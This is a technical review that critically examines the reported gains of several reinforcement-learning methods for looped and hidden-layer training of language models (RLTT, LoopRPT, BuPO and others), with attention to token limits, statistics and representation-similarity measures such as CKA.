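To test significance, they repeated the evaluation with ten sampling seeds at a temperature of 0.2 and ran paired $t$-tests. RLTT was significantly better on seven of the nine benchmarks for the smaller model and eight of nine for the larger. The exceptions were GSM8K for both models, where GRPO was slightly ahead, and AIME26 for the smaller one. On AIME24, the smaller model's 10-point gain shrank to 4.7 points under sampling, while the larger model's gain persisted (32.3% against 17.7%).

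The random seeds in these tests change only which answers are sampled, so the tests don't show how often a new training run would give the same result.

RLTT training took 49.1 hours, 10% less than GRPO's 54.4, because the model learned to write shorter answers. But RLTT needs more memory because it keeps the log-probabilities from every pass, so Williams and Tureci had to halve the number of tokens each GPU processed at once.

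RLTT also lowered the entropy of the final policy more than GRPO did, which can be a sign that a model's answers have become less varied. To check this, they measured pass@k at a temperature of 0.6. RLTT stayed ahead of GRPO on the harder benchmarks and its lead grew with $k$, which they take as evidence against a harmful collapse. But the answers had the same tight limits of 512 to 3,072 tokens, so a GRPO model that needs 5,000 tokens to solve a problem would fail every attempt, however varied its solutions are.

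### How much of the gain comes from finishing in time?

The most informative experiment varies the token limit on MATH-500 for the larger model:

| Token limit | Before training | GRPO | RLTT | RLTT's lead over GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 78.4 | 36.0 |
| 2,048 | 67.8 | 71.6 | 86.0 | 14.4 |
| 3,072 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 8.4 |
| 4,096 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 89.8 | 9.0 |

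RLTT's lead over GRPO is three quarters smaller at 4,096 tokens than at 1,024. RLTT needs only about 1,024 tokens to reach the accuracy that GRPO reaches with 3,072. That saving is useful, but it is not the same as solving harder problems.

Williams and Tureci partly allow for this in their main comparison. They give GRPO 3,072 tokens on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, but give RLTT 2,048 on MATH-500 and 512 on GSM8K. The extra tokens make a large difference on GSM8K, where the same GRPO model scores 93.9% with 3,072 tokens but 59.7% in another experiment, apparently with 512.

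The remaining 9-point lead at 4,096 tokens could reflect better reasoning, and the lead stopped shrinking between 3,072 and 4,096 tokens. But 4,096 tokens is still a tight limit for these models. *Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) allowed up to 16,384 tokens, and the smaller Ouro-Thinking model then scored 91.8% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, which is higher than the larger model's score after RLTT.

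The token limits matter even more on AIME24, where both methods had 3,072 tokens. RLTT raised the larger model to 33.3%, but Zhu and colleagues report 64.7% for the same model before RLTT. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices each, so guessing should score about 25%. The two untrained models scored only 12.1% and 18.7% with 2,048 tokens, most likely because they often ran out of tokens before choosing an answer. RLTT's largest gain outside mathematics was on GPQA, where it raised the larger model to 38.4%. Zhu and colleagues report 52.7% for that model before RLTT, although their prompts and grading differ.

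The training setup favors short answers. Williams and Tureci note that their reward depends only on correctness, not length. But an answer that reaches the 2,048-token limit without a result counts as wrong, and the untrained models often reach that limit. Both methods therefore reward a model for finishing sooner, and models trained with RLTT seem to learn this faster.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, RLTT leads to answers no longer than GRPO's. The proof weighs correctness against a penalty for each token, and assumes that this penalty is at least as high under RLTT as under GRPO because the early readouts are less certain. Neither training objective contains such a penalty, so the theorem shows that a higher penalty per token would shorten the best answer, but not that RLTT imposes one.

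### Do the early passes improve more?

If RLTT works by training the early passes, its advantage should be largest when the model stops early. Williams and Tureci write that it is, but their figures don't clearly support this. On MATH-500, with what appears to be the same 2,048-token limit for both methods, the larger model scored:

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 32.4 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 71.6 |
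| RLTT | 37.4 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 86.0 |
| RLTT's lead | 5.0 | 15.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

RLTT's lead over GRPO is smallest after one pass and nearly constant after that. On GSM8K, it is also smallest after one pass. RLTT with two passes beats GRPO with four, which would halve the computation per token. But shorter answers could explain this result, since they help at any number of passes.

A measurement of gradient quality has a similar problem. For each question, Williams and Tureci took the gradients from eight answers and divided the squared length of their average by the variation between them. They then averaged the logarithm of this ratio over questions. RLTT scored higher on AIME24 (−11.8 against −15.1) and BeyondAIME, and lower on GSM8K. They interpret the higher scores as a richer training signal.

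However, if all eight answers to a question get the same grade, every advantage is zero and so is the ratio (leaving aside the KL penalty). The paper adds $10^{-8}$ to the ratio before taking the logarithm, so the question contributes −18.4. Averages this close to −18.4 suggest that most questions gave no gradient. The score then mainly reflects how many questions had both right and wrong answers. It would rise on AIME24 because RLTT solves a few more problems there, and fall on GSM8K because RLTT solves nearly all the problems there.

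### RLTT with longer answers

Zhang's experiment also tests RLTT itself, using Williams and Tureci's released code on the smaller Thinking model. Each answer could have up to 16,384 tokens, eight times the original training limit. After 100 steps, the average accuracy over eight answers per problem was, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RLTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24 | 45.42 | 45.00 | 32.50 |
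| AIME25 | 40.83 | 40.83 | 27.92 |
| AIME26 | 42.08 | 45.00 | 29.17 |
| MATH-500 | 91.78 | 92.65 | 85.58 |
| AMC23 | 85.63 | 88.13 | 75.63 |
| Average | 61.15 | 62.32 | 50.16 |

RLTT made the model worse on every benchmark, by 11 points on average. The entropy of the first pass's readout fell from 1.68 to 0.38, and all four readouts ended at about that level. Under GRPO, the first readout's entropy hardly changed.

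Zhang suggests that the collapse comes from training the early passes on tokens sampled from the last pass. The comparison with GRPO partly supports this. Neither run had a KL penalty, and GRPO's clip had no effect because there was only one update per batch, so the lack of those limits can't by itself explain why only one run collapsed.

A KL penalty, which Williams and Tureci used in their experiments, might still have protected RLTT. Zhang also used different training problems and only one seed, and had less reason to tune RLTT because the paper proposes a competing method. The obvious next experiment is to restore the penalty while keeping the long answers.

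The damage would have been easy to miss during training. RLTT's accuracy on the training questions was 61.0% over the last ten steps, close to the 59.6% at the start of the GRPO run. Training answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and test answers at 0.6. A model with very low entropy makes fewer random errors at 1.0, which may have hidden a loss of ability.

Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that RLTT's memory use makes it difficult to train on long answers. Their own reward-free method, LoopOPD, avoids the mismatch that Zhang blames, because the second pass both writes the answers and is the pass being trained. It learns to imitate the last pass's readout, which comes from a frozen copy of the original model in one version and from the current model in the other, where the target changes during training.

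On the larger Thinking model, the average score over AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 rose from 55.49% to 59.37% with the frozen target and 62.36% with the changing one. GRPO reached 56.60%. These are the last pass's scores, so the improvement must have reached that pass through the shared weights. With either target, the gain came from imitation alone, so the imitation component of RLTT, and perhaps of IPA, may contribute more than the direct reward.

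### LoopRPT: a separate reward for each pass

LoopRPT, which Tang and colleagues published in March 2026, trains the model on the text of about 4,200 competition problems and their solutions instead of having it write answers, so the correct next token is always known. It starts from Ouro's base models instead of the Thinking versions.

The method compares the model with a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of itself. After each update, the teacher's weights move 0.5% of the way toward the model's current weights. Training uses only the 20% of tokens in each text for which the teacher's prediction has the highest entropy. For each of these tokens, the reward for stopping after pass $d$ is

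$$R(d) = \log \pi^{(d)}(x) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{(d^*)}(x) - c\,(d - d^*),$$

where $x$ is the correct token, $d^*$ is the pass at which the teacher would stop, and $c$ is a small cost per pass, between 0.02 and 0.03.

Suppose the teacher stops after three passes and gives the correct token a probability of 0.40, while the model gives it 0.20, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.43 after its four passes. With $c = 0.025$, the rewards are −0.643, −0.026, +0.049 and +0.047. The fourth pass predicts slightly better than the third, but the improvement is too small to offset the penalty for the extra computation.

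These rewards train the model in two ways. The first teaches it when to stop. The model processes each token eight times with random noise added to its hidden states, and each time it samples a stopping pass from the gate's probabilities. A policy gradient then makes the better-rewarded choices more likely. This is proper reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on the gate's own choice.

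The readouts learn differently, through ordinary next-token training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{readout}} = -\sum_{d=1}^{4} w_d \log \pi^{(d)}(x), \qquad w_d = \mathrm{softmax}_d\Big[e_d\big(1+\max(0,\hat A(d))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat A(d)$ is the reward after subtracting the average over the four passes and dividing by the standard deviation. The reward affects only the weights, usually only slightly. With exit probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the weights in the example are about 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.32. The first pass gets 18% of the weight despite its very poor reward. For the readouts, LoopRPT is therefore closer to deep supervision than to IPA or RLTT.

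### LoopRPT's results and controls

Tang and colleagues compared LoopRPT with two controls trained on the same data for the same number of steps. One continued ordinary next-token training and the other used GRPO. The table gives accuracy in percent. Hard tokens are the highest-entropy group in 200 held-out examples. The gate chose when to stop on these.

| Model | Training | Hard tokens | GSM8K |
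| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B | None | 33.91 | 78.17 |
| | Next-token | 34.29 | 77.63 |
| | GRPO | 33.00 | 4.17 |
| | LoopRPT | 34.82 | 78.92 |
| Ouro-2.6B | None | 34.35 | 81.76 |
| | Next-token | 35.21 | 82.41 |
| | GRPO | 33.00 | 6.63 |
| | LoopRPT | 37.24 | 85.36 |

LoopRPT also reduced the average number of passes on hard tokens, from 3.75 to 3.07 on the smaller model and from 3.51 to 2.28 on the larger. With long inputs, this cut the time per token by 22% and 39.5% respectively. Speed is the most convincing benefit, since the larger model became slightly more accurate even with fewer passes.

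The next-token control shows that extra training accounts for some of the accuracy gain. LoopRPT beats this control by 2.0 points on hard tokens and 3.0 on GSM8K with the larger model, but by only 0.5 and 1.3 points with the smaller one.

The GRPO control is much less useful because the run failed, scoring 4% on GSM8K. In the other experiments, GRPO did produce small gains on Ouro's Thinking models. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse rewards, but settings unsuited to a base model could also be the cause.

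Removing parts of the method suggests that most of the accuracy gain comes from supervised learning. On the smaller model, hard-token accuracy fell from 34.82% to 34.17% without the policy gradient and the KL penalty. Without the readout loss and the gate's entropy bonus, it fell to 33.75%, which is below the untrained model. The experiments lack a control that uses next-token training on the same hard tokens, with equal weights for all four readouts. This control would show whether the rewards add anything to the readouts' accuracy.

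One result does suggest that LoopRPT improves computation inside the loops. When the models had to answer GSM8K questions without writing out their reasoning, LoopRPT raised accuracy from 29.9% to 43.5% on the smaller model and from 41.3% to 67.3% on the larger. Written reasoning can't explain these gains, although part of them could come from learning the answer format.

Tang and colleagues' largest gain on a standard benchmark is harder to believe. The smaller model's MATH500 score rose from 20.6% to 37.0%, but the same model scored 71.7% before training on the full MATH test set, from which MATH500 is drawn. Zhu and colleagues report 82.4% on MATH500 for this model. The low starting score probably comes from a problem with prompting or answer extraction. On the full set, the smaller model gained 4.5 points and the larger gained 1.0.

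### Grading or steering the hidden states

An earlier method, LSRL (Ren, Findings of EMNLP 2025), gives intermediate states their own rewards in another way. It uses Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn has a block of four layers between fixed input and output layers, and during training it repeats the block 32 times on average (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 2026).

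LSRL decodes the intermediate states into text and has a separate language model, GPT-4.1 nano, score that text. It adds these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. Williams and Tureci cite gains of 4.27 points on GSM8K and 2.06 on MathQA, another set of word problems, and note that decoding and grading so many states is expensive.

According to Zhang, LSRL's gradient still passes only through the final output, so LSRL has many rewards but applies the loss in one place, while RLTT has one reward and applies the loss in four. An external grader can distinguish good intermediate states from bad ones within the same answer, which RLTT can't do, but it can only assess what appears in the decoded text.

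"Internal RL", which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in December 2025, freezes a pre-trained sequence model and trains a second network to steer it by changing its residual stream, rather than training readouts. These changes are the actions in the reinforcement learning sense, and each can guide the model's behavior over many steps. The second network learns from the reward which changes to make. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, this method learned from rare rewards where ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's outputs failed. Its exploration happens inside the model, whereas BuPO and RLTT never use the hidden readouts to choose actions. The experiments didn't use language models, so they don't show whether steering the residual stream would improve written reasoning.

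## Do the gains reflect better reasoning or shifted representations?

Tan and colleagues attribute BuPO's gains to the early appearance of high-level reasoning features at layer 6, which they call feature refinement. Their measurements show that layer 6's hidden states changed, but the objective would produce much of that change even if the model's reasoning did not improve. The BuPO and RLTT papers omit most of the experiments that could distinguish between the two explanations.

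### What each explanation predicts

If hidden-layer training improves reasoning, the model should solve unseen problems with sound steps as well as right answers. The improvement should also carry over to other tasks, and BuPO's small gains outside mathematics fit that prediction.

If training mainly shifts representations, layer 6's readout should reveal the next token earlier, but the model should still solve about the same set of problems. In the extreme case, as in nostalgebraist's example of rotated vectors, the readout would change even though the model's text stayed exactly the same.

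A shift in representations that doesn't change the output text can't raise accuracy, because accuracy depends only on that text. If the shift explanation is right, BuPO's gain must come from something else, such as the training schedule or better formatting, and the changes at layer 6 are a side effect.

Both explanations can be true. If layer 6 already holds part of the next-token prediction, the thirty layers above it may have more capacity for planning later steps, so the shift would cause the better reasoning. Or the first phase might shift the hidden states while the GRPO phase improves reasoning for unrelated reasons. Measuring both a shift and a gain in the same model isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

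"Better reasoning" could also mean that the model picks good methods more often, without learning new ones. Most evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning points to this weaker kind of improvement.

### The evidence for feature refinement

Tan and colleagues trained layer 6 of Qwen3-4B with IPA alone and compared its hidden states with those of the higher layers. As training went on, layer 6 became more similar to the final layers.

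They also tracked the entropy change across the whole layer, which differs from the module-by-module changes they use to choose a layer:

$$\Delta H^6_{\text{Layer}} = \mathcal{H}(h^6) - \mathcal{H}(h^5).$$

This moved toward what they call convergence, meaning that layer 6 increasingly narrowed the distribution it received from layer 5.

Neither result is surprising, given what IPA optimizes. For each token of a correct answer, IPA pushes layer 6's hidden state toward that token's unembedding vector. The final hidden state already points roughly that way, which is why the model wrote the token, so the push will tend to make the two states more similar.

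The three-token example shows that a layer's hidden state can become more similar to the final one even when there is nothing to learn. When every next token leads to a correct answer, the layer's state starts at $(1,0)$ and the final state at $(0,\ 2.08)$, so their cosine similarity is zero. A step of 0.5 along IPA's average push moves the layer's state to $(0.713,\ 0.278)$. If the layers above add the same vector as before, the final state becomes $(-0.288,\ 2.358)$, and the similarity rises to 0.25. The model's reasoning hasn't improved, because the choice of token at this point has no effect on the result.

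The entropy result has a similar weakness. IPA trains layer 6's readout to favor particular tokens but doesn't directly train layer 5's, so a growing entropy gap between them may only mean that the optimizer is working. A hidden state with a larger norm at layer 6 would also widen the gap, since the readout isn't normalized.

Both measurements come from runs that never switched to GRPO, so they don't show whether the similarity lasts through the 270 GRPO steps that follow in the full method. Measuring similarity in the runs with 50 and 70 IPA steps, which damaged the model, would be more informative. If layer 6 kept growing more similar to the final layer in those runs, that would show that similarity can rise while reasoning gets worse.

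### What cosine similarity ignores

Tan and colleagues don't name their similarity measure in the text, but they use cosine similarity elsewhere in the paper. For two hidden states $h$ and $g$, it is

$$\cos(h,g) = \frac{h\cdot g}{\|h\|\,\|g\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores their lengths, which is useful here because Qwen3's hidden states grow so much with depth. But it depends on the coordinates, so two layers that hold the same information in different coordinates can have a similarity of zero.

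A few large coordinates can also dominate cosine similarity. For example, if two hidden states of 1,000 numbers both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and the other 999 are unrelated random numbers with a typical size of 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.91. Without the large coordinate, it would be about zero.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that one to five coordinates, called "rogue dimensions", drove the variation in language models' similarity scores, and that removing just one often completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Yet these dimensions didn't drive the models' behavior, and seemed to handle only a small set of abilities related to things like punctuation and position in the text.

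If IPA enlarged a coordinate like this at layer 6, the layer could look much more like the final layer without containing any new reasoning features. The paper recommends standardizing the coordinates first, so that each varies by a similar amount. Tan and colleagues could repeat their measurement this way without new training.

### What CKA ignores

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two layers by how they arrange a set of inputs. It asks whether the prompts that have similar hidden states at one layer also have similar hidden states at the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the hidden states of the two layers, with one row per prompt, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

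$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The standard version runs from 0 to 1.

CKA does not change when the hidden states are all rotated together or uniformly rescaled. For example, if the hidden states of four prompts point north, east, south and west, and a later layer turns each of them by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between the layers is zero for every prompt. CKA is still 1 because the states have the same arrangement relative to each other.

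This makes the two measures useful together. If IPA only rotated layer 6's hidden states toward the coordinates of the final layer, cosine similarity would rise and CKA would stay the same. A rise in both would suggest more than a rotation, though not necessarily better reasoning. A few high-variance directions can also dominate CKA, and it doesn't show whether later layers use what the two layers share.

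Standard CKA also has a serious bias when there are few prompts. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. With $N$ samples and $P$ dimensions in each layer, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

For 30 prompts and 1,000 dimensions, two completely unrelated layers would score about 0.97.

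Murphy and colleagues also compared brain recordings with the layers of image-recognition networks. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images barely changed the standard CKA score, while a debiased version correctly fell to about zero. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise or breaking the match between inputs even raised the standard score.

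### RLTT's CKA analysis

Williams and Tureci used CKA to check for a particular failure in their looped models. RLTT trains every pass to predict the same tokens, so the early passes might become copies of the last one and leave the later passes with nothing to do. They ran 30 AIME 2026 problems through four passes and compared the hidden states after each of the first three passes with those after the fourth:

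| Training | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.974 |
| RLTT | 0.849 | 0.869 | 0.978 |

Under RLTT, the similarity rises with every pass, while under GRPO it dips at the second pass. Williams and Tureci conclude that the early passes haven't collapsed into the last one and that RLTT makes the path toward the final state steadier.

The first conclusion is reasonable for the states measured. The bias in CKA pushes scores up, so scores well below 1 mean that the early and final states differ. The second conclusion is weaker because it rests mainly on one difference, 0.869 against 0.788, measured on 30 prompts with the standard formula and no error bars. Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the baseline of 0.97 for random data doesn't apply directly. But even with 100 equally important directions, unrelated states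 would score about 0.76. Shuffling the prompts would give the right baseline for these models.

The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it is unclear whether RLTT made the second pass more similar to the last or GRPO made it less similar.

The choice of token also matters. Williams and Tureci use the last token of each prompt, and their mathematics template ends with the same marker for every problem. The hidden state there produces the first word of the answer, and in two examples they print, both models begin with "Okay". Because this position comes before any written reasoning, it may reveal little about how the model works through a problem.

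Similarity to the last pass also doesn't track how useful a pass is. The GRPO model's second pass is less similar to the fourth than its first pass is, but stopping after the second pass gives twice the MATH-500 accuracy of stopping after the first.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

Several studies of models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning show what a short training run usually changes inside the model and how to test for those changes. None of them trains a hidden layer's readout, so they can't settle the question for BuPO or RLTT.

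*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. A feature might respond to line breaks or arithmetic operators. Separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare, so the researchers trained one dictionary on hidden states from 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, covering 600 steps of GRPO. Each state uses 32 of the 12,288 features.

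To test whether the features that grew during training, mostly ones for formatting, had any effect, the researchers added their directions to the original model's hidden states at layer 27 of 28, without any further training. The results are in percent:

| Model | Right answer in any format | Right answer in required format | Uses required format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 27.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
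| Original with features added | 33.3 | 19.2 | 60.0 |
| After GRPO | 30.8 | 17.5 | 53.3 |

GRPO more than tripled the score its reward measured, but the share of right answers in any format hardly changed. Adding the features had a similar effect. The confidence intervals imply that the test had about 120 problems, so the differences in the first column could easily be due to chance.

Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect. The share of correct answers, regardless of format, reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in that test. This is the study's main evidence for a real gain in reasoning. If that test also had 120 problems, as the percentages suggest, the model solved 13 more problems than the original, which falls just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison.

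The study also identified a small set of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 20.8% to 11.7%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the original. This suggests that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed shift in the hidden states can't provide.

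Existing ability may account for more of the gain on easier problems than on harder ones. In another comparison, putting worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

This study has two limits that matter for BuPO. The dictionary leaves about half of the variation in the hidden states unexplained, so it could miss important changes. Ordinary training also changed the early layers very little. The largest feature change was 0.013 at layer 6, compared with 0.060 at layer 27. BuPO trains layer 6 directly and could change it in ways that would not have appeared in this study.

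### A few decisive tokens

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, examined the text instead of the hidden states. They compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning. They had the original model answer MATH-500 problems without random sampling, then checked which token the trained model ranked highest at every position in those answers.

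The two models disagreed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the original's top five and ranked second on average. (According to the table, 0.01% to 0.12% of choices fell outside the top five, although the text gives the figure as zero.) The original model's entropy was roughly 8 to 13 times higher where the models disagreed than where they agreed, so training mostly changed choices that were already uncertain.

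Akgül and colleagues then replaced the original model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed, which reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The design almost guarantees this result because, without randomness in decoding, these replacements produce the trained model's answer. The more useful result is from the random control, where inserting other plausible tokens gave no improvement.

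Another version of the test is more informative because it doesn't use the disagreements to decide where to intervene. It replaced tokens only where the original model's entropy was above a threshold, which was 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. This matched the trained model in one pair, came close in another and clearly improved on the original model in the other two. A small number of uncertain choices therefore accounts for much of the gain.

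Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among solutions the model already knows and doesn't teach new abilities. The results support the first claim better than the second, because a small change in the text may come from a large change in reasoning. For example, a single token can commit a solution to induction or to proof by contradiction, and choosing between them may require working out much of the problem first.

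Training experiments by Akgül and colleagues show that the change is easy to learn. A small adapter with under 0.5% of the model's parameters matched the RL-trained models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K after learning to imitate them on 100 problems. Their ReasonMaxxer method trains such an adapter on 50 problems with 20 answers each and applies the training signal only to high-entropy tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 47.2% over six benchmarks for about $5 of computing. Two models trained with full reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. Akgül and colleagues call the method RL-free, but it still grades answers and weights them by GRPO-style advantages, so its results are evidence against the need for long training runs more than against the need for rewards.

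The changes in the weights are simple too. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced the change in each weight matrix with its rank-1 part, the product of one column vector and one row vector, scaled up to the size of the original change. The resulting models kept about 99% of the trained models' accuracy on average. The share of the gain kept is a stricter measure. If training raised a score from 60% to 75%, a model scoring 74.25% would keep 99% of the accuracy but 95% of the gain.

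Supervised fine-tuning and distillation didn't produce such simple changes. This suggests an easy test for BuPO, because IPA combines a reward component with an imitation component. If the changes to layers 1 to 6 after the first phase were spread over many directions, the phase would look more like distillation than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Average scores can't distinguish better reasoning from shifted representations. In the vision-language models that Li and colleagues studied, benchmark accuracy rose at every stage of training, but separate measures of visual ability and text-only reasoning did not.

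### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test of feature refinement would be to copy layers 1 to 6 from a BuPO model into a GRPO model that started from the same weights, and to make the opposite swap. If BuPO's lower layers raised the GRPO model's score, they would contain something useful even to upper layers that had never adapted to them. If the gain stayed with BuPO's upper layers, the first phase probably helped by changing what those layers learned later.

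Transplanting layers can itself damage a model, so the experiment would need a control that swaps the same layers between two GRPO runs. Qwen3-8B would be a cleaner choice than Qwen3-4B because its input and output embeddings are separate. Li and colleagues have transplanted layers for ordinary reinforcement learning, but Tan and colleagues report no transplants for BuPO.

To test whether the changes at layer 6 matter, researchers could train a shared sparse autoencoder on that layer of the original, GRPO and BuPO models, find the features that changed only under BuPO, and remove them while the BuPO model solves problems. If accuracy fell to GRPO's level, and removing random features of similar size had no effect, the changed features would be helping the model solve problems. If only layer 6's readout got worse, they would be a side effect. The sparse-autoencoder study provides a template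 for this test, but neither the BuPO paper nor the RLTT paper includes it.

A separately fitted lens could show whether training added information to layer 6 or only changed how that information is represented. The test involves fitting one tuned lens to layer 6 of the original model and another to layer 6 of the trained model, then measuring how well each predicts the next token in the same set of correct solutions. The solutions need to be fixed because training might make the model's own answers more predictable. If the raw readout improved but the new lens did no better than the old one, training would have mostly moved existing information into the coordinates of the unembedding matrix. If the new lens did better, layer 6 would hold more information about the next token. That information could help reasoning, but the result wouldn't prove that it had. Neither paper reports this test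 either.

None of these three experiments can replace reading the solutions. That test needs problems written after training and graders who check every step without knowing which model wrote the answer. Williams and Tureci used problems from AIME 2026, which took place after Ouro's release, but they graded only the final answers. Tan and colleagues report no comparable test for BuPO.

The most useful solutions to read would be BuPO's solutions to problems that it answers correctly and GRPO doesn't. If most of them were sound, the extra right answers would reflect better reasoning, whatever had happened at layer 6. The accuracy gain would be larger than the improvement in reasoning if many solutions reached the right number through invalid steps.
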